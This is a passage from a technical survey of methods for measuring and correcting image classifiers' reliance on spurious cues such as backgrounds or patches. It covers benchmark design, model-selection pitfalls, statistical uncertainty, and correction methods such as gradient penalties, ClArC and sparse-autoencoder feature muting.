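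The difference C − S is misleading by itself, because a model that tolerates noise well will score high on both, whatever it relies on. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) therefore divides the difference by the largest difference possible for a model with the same mean accuracy a:

RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (C + S) / 2

If the mean is 0.9, for example, C can be at most 1 and S at least 0.8, so the difference can be at most 0.2.

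For a ResNet-50 with standard training, C was 0.5202 and S was 0.1212. The difference is 0.3990 and the mean is 0.3207, so RCS = 0.3990 / (2 × 0.3207) = 0.622. Singla and colleagues report 0.624 because they averaged the RCS values of four training runs.

The best correction tested added noise outside the core region during training and penalised the gradient there, which raised RCS to 0.759. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with noise, because the test uses the same kind of noise as the training. The gradient penalty alone gave 0.633, a gain much smaller than the variation between runs. The noise is also mild enough to leave the background recognisable, so a high RCS does not show how the model would handle a background that is typical of the wrong class.

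### Tests with equal groups

A test set with equal groups includes many images in which the cue contradicts the label, and these can be real, unedited images. Delzer and Bender used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases. They took images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour, and made the hospital match the diagnosis in 98% of the training images. The standard model reached 99.0% accuracy on validation images with the same correlation. On 6,800 test images in equal groups, its average group accuracy (AGA) was 55.3% and its worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 9.2%.

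If a correction raises both figures, the model now relies less on the difference between those two hospitals. But both hospitals supplied training images, so even a perfect score would not show that the model works at a third hospital.

### The known cue in a new form

The Waterbirds test set has the same weakness, because all four combinations of bird and background also occur in training. Spawrious withholds the test combinations from training. To make the dataset, Lynch and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, Labrador and corgi) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). They varied the fur, pose and time of day in the prompts. They then ran an image-captioning model on each picture and kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". The final dataset has 152,064 images.

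In the one-to-one version, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of its images in one training set and 87% in another, and against a shared background in the rest. In the easiest variant, bulldogs appear mostly in the desert and Labradors mostly on dirt, with the beach as the shared background. At test time, all bulldogs are on dirt and all Labradors are in the desert. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share another pair. The pairs are swapped at test time.

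Six training methods all reached 98–99% accuracy on images like the training images. This accuracy did not predict how they would differ on the hardest many-to-many test, where they scored between 54% and 69% with a ResNet-50.

Even here, the model has seen each test background behind another breed. Kirichenko and colleagues placed ImageNet-9 objects on paintings. Retraining the last layer on Mixed-Rand images improved accuracy on these pictures too, although none of the retraining images had a painting as background. This is better evidence that the model had learned to give less weight to backgrounds in general.

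### A new hospital, camera or image collection

The same corrected network improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that these images differ from photographs mainly in ways other than the background. The small gain is therefore consistent with a successful correction of the background cue.

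A new hospital may have different scanners, patients and rates of disease, as well as spurious cues that nobody has identified. Good accuracy there is the most direct evidence that the model is useful outside its training data. But a model that has stopped using the original cue may still do poorly there for another reason, so poor accuracy doesn't show that the correction failed.

A good result at a new hospital can also be misleading, because a model that detects chest drains will still do well if that hospital treats collapsed lungs with a drain before taking the X-ray. The most informative test uses a new source and reports accuracy separately for patients with and without the drain. Benchmarks with more than one cue, such as UrbanCars, can show whether the model has merely switched to another cue.

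### Choosing the settings

Every correction has settings, such as the weight of the penalty, the layer it applies to and the number of training passes. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation images held out from training. If those images carry the same spurious correlation as the training images, choosing settings this way can undo the correction.

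Suppose there are 200 validation images, and the cue matches the label in 98% of them. A model that uses only the cue gets 196 right. A corrected model that is 95% accurate in every group gets about 190 right. Selecting by ordinary accuracy would therefore keep the biased model, even though it would score only 50% if the groups were the same size, while the corrected model would still score 95%.

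Selecting by AGA would favour the corrected model, but doing so requires a cue label for every validation image. A validation set with equal groups also favours the corrected model, even without cue labels, because a model that uses the cue does badly on it. Either way, the method has received information about the cue.

Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this field use group labels to tune their settings, including methods that train without them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model to detect likely minority images, then trains a second model with more weight on those images. It needs no group labels for the training images, but its 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on group labels for the validation images.

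Heo and colleagues tested their methods on digits next to a colour patch that revealed the label in training. They mismatched the patch and the digit in both the validation and test images, so they selected models using the same change they were testing for. Lynch and colleagues instead selected models on held-out images from the training environments. Their results are closer to what a developer could expect without knowing how the cue will change.

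Delzer and Bender tuned one method without group labels. The method edits images until the model changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. They stopped training when the teacher agreed with the model most often. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in their experiments it was a network trained on data with equal-sized groups, which is another way for information about the cue to influence the tuning.

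### How many images are enough?

Even a suitable measure is unreliable when the groups are tiny. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender built, each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and one image changes the AGA by 12.5 points.

The biased Camelyon17 model misclassified two of its 200 validation images, which were the only two in one minority group. Its average group accuracy (AGA) on the validation set was therefore (100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 75%, about 20 points higher than on the large test set.

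Selecting a model on very few validation images becomes less reliable as more settings are tried. A model that is right half the time in both minority groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four of their validation images correctly. On average, two out of 32 such models would do so. Delzer and Bender consider selection on so few images inherently unreliable. On a synthetic dataset, they ran the same correction once with the true cue labels and once with nearly identical labels from SpRAy, and the test AGA was 79.6% in one run and 86.8% in the other.

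For a group of n test images and an accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 14 of 25 images right, its accuracy is 56% and the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 36% to 76%. The table gives the standard error at 50% accuracy for other group sizes.

| Images in the group | Example from Delzer and Bender | Standard error |
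|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minority group, validation | 35 points |
| 165 | Minority group, CelebA hair colour test | 3.9 points |
| 400 | Each group, synthetic squares test | 2.5 points |
| 1,700 | Each group, Camelyon17 test | 1.2 points |
| 4,850 | Each group, CelebA smiling test | 0.7 points |

On the hair colour test, retraining the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. In a group of 165 photographs, that is a difference of four.

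Measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) also tends to be too low when groups are small, because the lowest score is often low partly by chance. If two groups both have a true accuracy of 60% and 25 test images each, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 54% or 55%.

The standard error covers only the variation from the choice of test images. Results also vary between training runs with different random seeds, and a larger test set does not reduce that variation. When Singla and colleagues trained with noise outside the core region but without the gradient penalty, core accuracy rose from 52.0% to 59.2%, though it varied by about 6.4 points between runs. Delzer and Bender started from a single biased model per dataset, so their results do not measure how much the ranking of corrections depends on that model.

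A published result should state where the information about the cue came from, including any masks, cue labels, paired images or teacher. It should also report which images and measure the researchers used to choose the settings, how many images each validation and test group contained, and how many seeds they ran. Without these details, a rise in WGA from 56% to 72% is hard to interpret. It amounts to only four more correct answers if the group has 25 images and the researchers ran one seed, but it is very unlikely to be chance if the group has 1,700 images and several seeds show similar gains.

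## How does penalising the use of image regions work?

Training can penalise a model for using irrelevant pixels by making the loss grow with the attribution map's values inside a mask of those pixels. Most such penalties build on the one Ross and colleagues introduced.

### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as the attribution. Their loss has three terms:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

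The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss on the labels, where p_nk is the probability the model gives to class k for image n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises only gradients at irrelevant pixels, because the mask A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The third term, weight decay, keeps the weights θ small.

The penalty isn't designed to enlarge the gradients at relevant pixels, because nobody knows in advance how large those should be, and they are naturally small when the model is already confident in its answer.

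In each training step, the program runs an image through the network and computes the class probabilities and the cross-entropy. It then works backwards from the log probabilities to the pixels to get the input gradient, squares its values inside the mask and adds them up. Finally, it updates the weights using the gradient of the whole loss, which includes this sum.

In an invented example, a model has two inputs, bird and background. Its waterbird score is s = w₁ · bird + w₂ · background, and its waterbird probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Both inputs and both weights are 1, so s = 2 and p = 0.88. The picture shows a waterbird, so the cross-entropy is −log 0.88, or 0.13. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to the background is (1 − 2p) · w₂ = −0.76, and its square is 0.58. With λ₁ = 0.2 and no weight decay, the penalty adds 0.12 to the loss.

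| | Bird weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the label loss | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gradient of the penalty, times 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.30 |
| Total gradient | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| Weight after a step of size 1 | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The label loss alone would raise both weights equally. With the penalty, the bird weight still rises, but the background weight falls. If λ₁ were 1, the bird weight would also fall, to 0.80, because making the prediction less confident lowers the penalty.

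Validation accuracy can favour a biased model, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the penalty are about equal, as they are in the example. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random at test time. A small network trained in the standard way was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% accurate on the test images. With the squares masked and the penalty switched on, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

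### Other attributions to penalise

Reducing a gradient by gradient descent requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes time and memory to compute. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid this with contextual decomposition, which splits the class score into β, the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and γ, everything else. The split starts at the input, and each layer carries both parts forward to the final score. Their penalty, CDEP, is the absolute difference between β and a target set by the user (zero for an irrelevant region).

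Because the calculation runs forwards through the network, ordinary training can lower the penalty with little extra memory. It is also possible to freeze the early layers and retrain only the last ones. β measures what a group of pixels contributes together, whereas the input gradient treats each pixel separately.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign photographs contain a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones do. A program identified patches as regions whose colour differed from light skin, a rule that would need changing for darker skin. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a random malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a random benign one. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with standard training, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the gradient penalty.

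The comparison disadvantaged the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings. CDEP's gain was also small, since leaving the patched images out of training gave an AUC of 0.88. The dataset has no malignant photographs with patches, so researchers cannot use it to test what happens when a patch lies next to a cancer, where the cue would do the most harm.

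Other penalties use Grad-CAM, typically by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the mask, squaring the values and adding them up. This takes less computation because the gradient only has to pass back through the last layers. But the map is coarse. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small cue beside the object may fall in the same cell as part of the object.

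### How many masks are needed, and how exact must they be?

To save the work of drawing exact outlines, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used boxes around the objects instead. They compared several penalties on networks pretrained on ImageNet. Their own, the energy loss, rewards the model for a high value of

energy = positive attribution inside the box / positive attribution in the whole image

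With the energy loss, the model can use any of the pixels in the box. An older penalty, the L1 loss, pushes the map to fill the box evenly, including any background in the corners.

On the PASCAL VOC photographs, using boxes for only 25 images (1% of the training set) raised the energy by up to 23 percentage points and lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% hardly affected results with the energy loss but clearly worsened those with the L1 loss.

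Those results mainly concern the attribution maps. To test accuracy, Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds with perfect confounding and bounding boxes for 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy (WGA), averaged over four runs, rose from 43.4% with standard training to 51.1% with the L1 loss and 56.1% with the energy loss. A few rough boxes helped, but models trained with the energy loss still misclassified about 44% of the waterbirds on land.

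In a reversed version of the task, the model had to recognise the background, and the mask marked the bird as irrelevant. The energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6% to 62.8%. Because bird and background were perfectly confounded in training, the labels were the same for both tasks, so the boxes alone determined which feature the penalty favoured.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that poor masks lower accuracy. This is consistent with the result for enlarged boxes, because the effect of a mask's errors depends on whether they mark the core feature as irrelevant. An enlarged box still contains the whole object, so the penalty never falls on the core feature. The paper's example of a poor mask mainly covers the surroundings of the dogs in a picture, so training on it would teach the model to ignore the dogs.

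### Doing without hand-drawn masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a way to make masks automatically. They train a first model, mark the pixels where its gradient is largest, and penalise a second model for using those pixels. Repeating this gives a series of models that rely on different pixels, and an expert picks the one that relies on the most appropriate ones. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy on ordinary digits. But some later models used the grey squares again, so someone still has to examine each model.

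Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, looked for suspect regions by changing parts of the image. They added a square to small pictures of clothing, always in the same place for a given class. To test a picture of a sneaker, they divided it into 49 patches and replaced each in turn with the patch in the same position from 50 pictures of shirts. After each replacement, they ran the model 100 times with random neurons switched off and averaged its outputs to estimate its certainty. They suspected the patch whose replacement lowered certainty most, which in their examples was the one with the added square.

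Hagos and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with a Grad-CAM penalty on the added squares. The model became less sensitive to swaps, with the average change in certainty falling from 0.50 to 0.15. However, they used existing masks for the fine-tuning, not the regions the search had found. The patches were also exactly the size of the added squares, which made the search easier. On natural photographs, replacing the core feature could lower certainty just as much, so a person would have to judge which suspect regions are spurious. They did not report accuracy on images where the square was misleading.

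A method from May 2026 replaces masks with cue labels. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the class and the other predicts the cue, such as the background. For each image, the program computes a Grad-CAM map for both networks and penalises their similarity:

L = class loss + λ_c · cue loss + λ_sim · similarity(class map, cue map)

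If both networks use the water, their maps overlap and the penalty rises. The class network can lower the penalty by using other regions, ideally the bird. To save time, the program treats the Grad-CAM channel weights as constants when it computes the gradient of the penalty, which avoids computing a gradient of a gradient. Training still takes about twice as long as standard training because there are two networks.

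Medina and colleagues compared eX2L with standard training and with Group DRO, which trains mainly on the group with the highest loss. The table shows WGA over three runs, with standard deviations. "Hard Spawrious" is the hardest many-to-many test of dog breeds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour and the cue is gender. The two eX2L rows use different measures of map similarity.

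| Method | Waterbirds | Hard Spawrious | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.7 ± 21.1% | 54.9 ± 2.5% | 39.6 ± 2.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.0 ± 1.2% | 54.4 ± 1.4% | 84.1 ± 0.6% |
| eX2L, absolute difference | 87.5 ± 0.6% | 66.3 ± 8.7% | 82.6 ± 2.0% |
| eX2L, cosine similarity | 85.7 ± 0.7% | 64.3 ± 13.3% | 84.1 ± 1.6% |

The penalty accounts for only part of the large gains over standard training on Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO and eX2L drew equally from every group during training, while standard training drew images at random. In a preliminary test of eleven similarity measures on Waterbirds, eX2L reached 80% to 86% WGA on validation images with balanced sampling, but at most 53% with random sampling. The researchers did not report results for standard training with balanced sampling, which would have separated the two effects.

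The comparison with Group DRO is fairer, since both methods used balanced sampling. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two were about equally accurate. On hard Spawrious, eX2L was about 12 points better, but its results varied widely between runs and depended heavily on the choice of similarity measure. One of the five measures in the full comparison gave only 38.0% there.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

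A gradient only describes how the model responds to very small changes to an image. Suppose a cue c is either 0 or 1 in every training image, and the model's output is 3c² − 2c³. The slope, 6c − 6c², is zero at 0 and 1 and positive only between them, where there are no training images. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, even though changing the cue from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1.

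Smoothness limits how much the output can change between two points where the slope is zero. If the points are one unit apart and the slope changes by at most M per unit of c, the output can change by at most M/4. In the example, M is 6. If M were 0.4, the output could change by at most 0.1.

Heo and colleagues make the argument formally with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to possible functions and updates them to fit the data. Its length scale determines how far an input must move before the output can change much. They consider a core feature x₁ and a cue x₂, and require the slope along x₂ to be zero at every training point. They then derive a lower bound on how much the output changes when the cue shifts by δ:

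f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

Θ stands for a quantity that grows at the same rate as the expression in brackets. The ratio α/β is the expected value of the inverse squared length scale, so it is small only when the function is very smooth. Making the output insensitive to the cue therefore requires a small α/β. The proof uses an approximation that assumes δ is small compared with the distance to the training points, so the formula is better read as showing how the change scales than as an exact minimum.

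Weight decay smooths the whole function, so it limits how sharply the model can respond to the core feature as well as to the cue. In principle, one could require smoothness only along the cue, but a deep network has no separate smoothness setting for each feature.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the horizontal coordinate is the core feature and the vertical coordinate is the cue. A model that ignores the cue should separate the classes with vertical lines. When they trained a three-layer network with the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical near the training points but curved between them, so the predicted class still depended on the cue. With strong weight decay, the boundary became nearly straight.

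They also analyse a two-layer network of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative. A neuron that is off for a training image adds nothing to the gradient for that image, but it can switch on when the cue changes. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, c − 0.5), where c is the value of the cue, has zero slope at c = 0 but outputs 0.5 at c = 1. In this analysis, the possible change in output grows with the squared size of the weights and with the size of the change in the cue. Smaller weights reduce this possible change, but they also weaken the network's response to everything else.

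### Training on altered regions

Instead of penalising the slope at the training image, Heo and colleagues change the pixels inside the mask and train the model to keep giving the correct label. For an image x with label y and mask m, the loss is

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max_ε ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, and ε is a change of at most κ to each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the change affects only the masked pixels. The maximum picks the change that hurts the model most. Since no program can try every change, they tested three approximations:

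- **Random noise:** average the loss over random changes.
- **Worst-case search:** start with a change and adjust it over several steps, here seven, to increase the loss.
- **Interval bounds:** give each masked pixel a range of values, compute the range of each class score and train on the least favourable combination. This works best on small networks.

On the points in the plane, interval bounds gave nearly vertical lines without weight decay. Heo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much the model's output can change with the cue. The bound is proportional to C, the largest distance along the cue from any possible input to one where the trained model has a low loss. Better coverage of the possible cue values makes C smaller, so the model can ignore the cue without being equally smooth along the core feature.

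The weakness of this approach appears when many pixels carry the cue. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the correct answer exactly, and one core feature equals the answer plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model then gives the core feature a weight of

K / (K + D)

and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D). For K = 10, the core feature's weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 with 90. A single noisy copy of the answer is unreliable, but the noise in 90 copies largely averages out. Their mean has a variance of 1/90, lower than the core feature's 1/10, so the model still does best by relying mainly on the cue.

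This result depends on each pixel getting its own noise. If training added the same random shift to all 90 features, averaging them would not reduce the noise, and the core feature would keep its weight of 0.91. Replacing a whole background coherently may therefore work better than adding independent noise to its pixels.

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on the skin photographs with coloured patches and on their own, harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which a colour block that reveals the label fills half of each picture. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) over three runs, with standard deviations.

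| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5 ± 5.4% | 55.9 ± 2.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 ± 1.1% | 60.2 ± 7.4% |
| Random noise | 19.5 ± 1.4% | 55.2 ± 6.6% |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 ± 0.3% | 64.4 ± 4.3% |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 95.8 ± 0.4% | 67.5 ± 1.1% |

Random noise helped little on Decoy-MNIST, as the calculation would suggest for a cue spread over half the image. The combination did far better than either of its parts. To explain such gains, the researchers compared the gradient penalty with interval bounds, another pair that worked much better together. The gradient penalty shrank the gradients on both the colour block and the digit, leaving the block's tiny but still 26% as large as the digit's. With interval bounds, the gradient on the block was much larger in absolute terms but only 5% as large as that on the digit. The gradient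 penalty had dampened the model's response to both features, while interval bounds had shifted the balance towards the digit.

The combination also improved results on a small set of natural photographs from Salient ImageNet, covering six classes. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) rose from 0.479 with standard training to 0.525 with the gradient penalty and 0.650 with the combination. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, but only to 94.6% with the combination. However, training on the skin photographs took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as with standard training, and 7 times as long with the combination.

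The gains on the skin photographs are smaller, and they obscure a serious drawback. The next table shows accuracy by group. The WGA in the previous table can be lower than every figure in a row here because it averages the accuracy of each run's worst group, and the worst group can differ between runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
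| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Worst-case search | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The gradient penalty cut accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%, so the share of missed cancers rose from about 20% to 37%. Part of the original accuracy probably came from the cue. Cancerous lesions never have a patch in this dataset, so a model that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms on benign lesions. Without the cue, the model catches fewer cancers and raises fewer false alarms. WGA rose because benign lesions without a patch were the worst group, but this may not be an improvement for a screening tool, where a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. The gradient penalty's accuracy on cancerous lesions also varied by 11.3 points between runs, so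 the size of the loss is uncertain.

The corrected models still relied on the patch. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign photographs, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for models corrected with worst-case search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those corrected with interval bounds. These results varied by about 17 points between runs, but the accuracy of a model that ignored the patch should have changed little.

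CDEP did much worse in these experiments than Rieger and colleagues found. On the harder Decoy-MNIST, its WGA was 10.0%, no better than standard training. On the skin photographs, it was 60.9%, about the same as the gradient penalty. Heo and colleagues used a small network without pretraining, while Rieger and colleagues used a larger, pretrained one and different measures, so the ranking of the penalties seems to depend on the network and the test.

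Methods that hide part of an image can also introduce a new cue, because the outline of the hidden region may reveal what was there. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares such training methods on pictures of clothing and avoids this problem by covering the garment with a circle instead of a shape that matches its outline.

### Cues that a mask cannot isolate

When a cue and the core feature occupy the same pixels, a mask that removes one also removes the other. A colour cast from a camera affects the whole image, including the object. A misleading texture may lie on the object. Size depends on how much of the image the object fills, so it is not located in particular pixels, and removing it would mean masking the object.

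Rieger and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving each class of digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours at test time. Standard training and the gradient penalty both reached 0.2% accuracy, whereas guessing would give 10%. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalising the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This needed no mask, but it worked only because the researchers could describe the difference between colour and shape in terms of pixels.

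The maps in eX2L have a similar difficulty. In a preliminary comparison on another test with coloured digits, every similarity measure gave at most 22% WGA on validation images with random sampling, but 55% to 68% with balanced sampling. Separating the maps was therefore not enough to remove the colour cue without balanced sampling. Medina and colleagues give a similar explanation for CelebA, where the regions that reveal hair colour and gender overlap, so a strict penalty on overlap also discourages the model from looking at the hair.

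The skin photographs may also contain such a cue. According to Heo and colleagues, benign lesions with a patch consistently appear at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a model that ignores the patch. A mask over the patch does not address this difference in scale.

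## How does penalising a direction inside the network work?

A mask cannot isolate a cue such as a colour cast, but the cue may still be separable from the core feature inside the network, because a later layer can represent colour and shape with different activations. Researchers can then correct the model along the cue's concept direction. They need a label for each image showing whether the cue is present, but not a drawn outline of the cue.

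The methods in this section split the network at a chosen layer. The layers up to that point, the encoder, turn an image into a list of activations z. The remaining layers, the head, turn z into class scores. The concept direction v has one entry for each activation in z and is scaled to length 1. The dot product v · z measures how much of the cue the activations contain.

### Removing the cue or adding it to every image

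*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which sets the amount of the cue to the same value in every image:

z′ = z − (v · z) v + (v · r) v

The second term removes the amount of the cue in the image, and the third adds the amount at a reference point r. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) sets r to the average activations of images without the cue, while Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) uses the average activations of images with it.

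Suppose a head outputs 2a + 3b, where a tracks the bird and b tracks a water background. It labels a picture "waterbird" when the output is above zero. The cue lies along b, so v = (0, 1). On average, b is 0.2 without water and 1.2 with it. P-ClArC fixes b at 0.2, so the output becomes 2a + 0.6. A-ClArC fixes b at 1.2, so it becomes 2a + 3.6.

| Picture | a | b | Original output | P-ClArC | A-ClArC, before retraining |
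|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.6 |

The original head mislabels the landbird on water. P-ClArC corrects this error without training, because the head already classified pictures without water correctly. A-ClArC at first makes the head classify every picture as a waterbird, so the head has to be retrained. The original algorithm adds the cue to a random share of the activations during retraining. The head is then trained on many landbirds with a water signal, so the signal stops predicting the label.

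Adding a cue is often easier to model than removing it, which is one reason to prefer adding. An opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it, so they can't be recovered, but pasting one onto a clean image is easy. The distinction between adding and removing is less clear when the cue has no natural "absent" state. Delzer and Bender give the example of colour casts, where someone has to choose arbitrarily which colour counts as the cue.

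P-ClArC assumes that everything else the head needs lies at right angles to v. A misaligned direction can do great damage. If the estimate were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), projection would change the weights from (2, 3) to

(2, 3) − 3.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

The head would lose almost all of its response to the bird, and the little that remained would have the wrong sign.

Projection also applies to every class, including classes for which the feature is legitimate. Anyone who retrains the model after inserting the projection has to freeze the encoder. Otherwise, as Delzer and Bender note, the encoder may learn to represent the cue along another direction, which the projection doesn't remove.

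### Penalising the sensitivity to the cue

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed a third version, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). It leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · (∇_z [Σ_c m_c s_c(z)] · v)²

Here s_c is the score of class c, and m_c is a weight that determines how the penalty treats that class. The gradient along v measures how fast the scores change when the activations move slightly in the direction of the cue. This is the penalty of Ross and colleagues, except that it uses a direction in the activations instead of a mask over the pixels.

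In the example, the output's gradient is (2, 3). Its dot product with (0, 1) is 3, and squaring that gives a penalty of 9. The penalty's gradient with respect to the weight on b is 2 · 3 = 6. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one training step on the penalty alone lowers that weight from 3 to 2.4 and the penalty from 9 to 5.76. The penalty does not affect the weight on a, though the label loss may change both weights.

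With the misaligned direction (0.6, 0.8), the penalty is zero whenever 0.6 times the weight on a plus 0.8 times the weight on b equals zero, as it does for the weights (2, −1.5). A head with these weights still responds to the bird, but water now lowers its waterbird score. The penalty is therefore less destructive than projection here, but the head still uses the cue.

The weights m_c matter because the cue's effects on different classes' scores can cancel. If the cue raises one class's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3, equal weights give a penalty of zero. Dreyer and colleagues found that choosing each m_c at random from −1 and 1 works better. In this example, the penalty would then be 0 half the time and 36 the other half, averaging 18, the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

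Setting all but one of the weights to zero limits the correction to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues did this for a network that had learned to associate a timestamp with the tench, a fish. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", which depend on similar features. RR-ClArC avoided this drop when they applied it to the tench class alone.

They tested the methods on three networks and four datasets. In three of the datasets they added a cue to one class. In the fourth, CelebA, the networks had learned that people with a collar rarely have blonde hair. RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the cue in all 12 combinations, though it tied with P-ClArC in one. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a small image network, on two of the datasets. In the hand X-rays the cue is extra brightness, and in the skin photographs it is a barely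 visible message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values.

| Correction | Hand X-rays, no cue | Hand X-rays, cue in all | Skin photographs, no cue | Skin photographs, cue in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.1% | 46.3% | 81.8% | 56.8% |
| Pixel gradient penalty | 74.5% | 47.9% | 78.7% | 61.1% |
| P-ClArC | 75.0% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 59.9% |
| A-ClArC | 74.8% | 57.4% | 77.1% | 65.0% |
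| RR-ClArC | 71.1% | 74.2% | 78.5% | 71.2% |

Penalising pixels hardly helped with brightness, because a mask for that cue has to cover the whole image. P-ClArC gave erratic results. With another network, EfficientNet-B0, its accuracy on clean skin photographs fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. Such damage is expected when the cue's direction overlaps with useful features.

RR-ClArC lengthened training by about 20% on the VGG-16 network, compared with about 73% for the pixel penalty, because the extra gradient only has to pass back to the chosen layer. All layers up to that point stay frozen so that the direction the researchers measured still represents the cue.

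These experiments were an easier test than one with perfect confounding, because the class that carried the cue also contained images without it. Delzer and Bender point out that all three ClArC methods need at least one class containing images both with and without the cue to estimate the direction.

### Muting many learned features

A single direction may not capture everything the network represents about a cue. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations just before the last layer into many features. They computed how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of the cue and set the 1% with the highest correlations to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilt the activations from the remaining features, and the original last layer classified them without retraining.

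With 25 labelled images from each of the four Waterbirds groups, this method raised the worst-group accuracy (WGA) of a ResNet-50 from 67.9% to 83.3%. Retraining the last layer on the same number of images gave 78.4%. With only 50 labelled images, all of one class but covering both backgrounds, the method reached 81.8%.

The result depends on the network. With the older AlexNet, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, while retraining the last layer reached 58.4%. Ahsan and colleagues had a balanced validation set of 800 labelled images, but they argue users could do without it because accuracy stayed roughly level until they had muted over 70% of the features. Muting's advantage over last-layer retraining on the ResNet-50 is uncertain because each test group contained 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 80% accuracy.

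### Four measures of reliance

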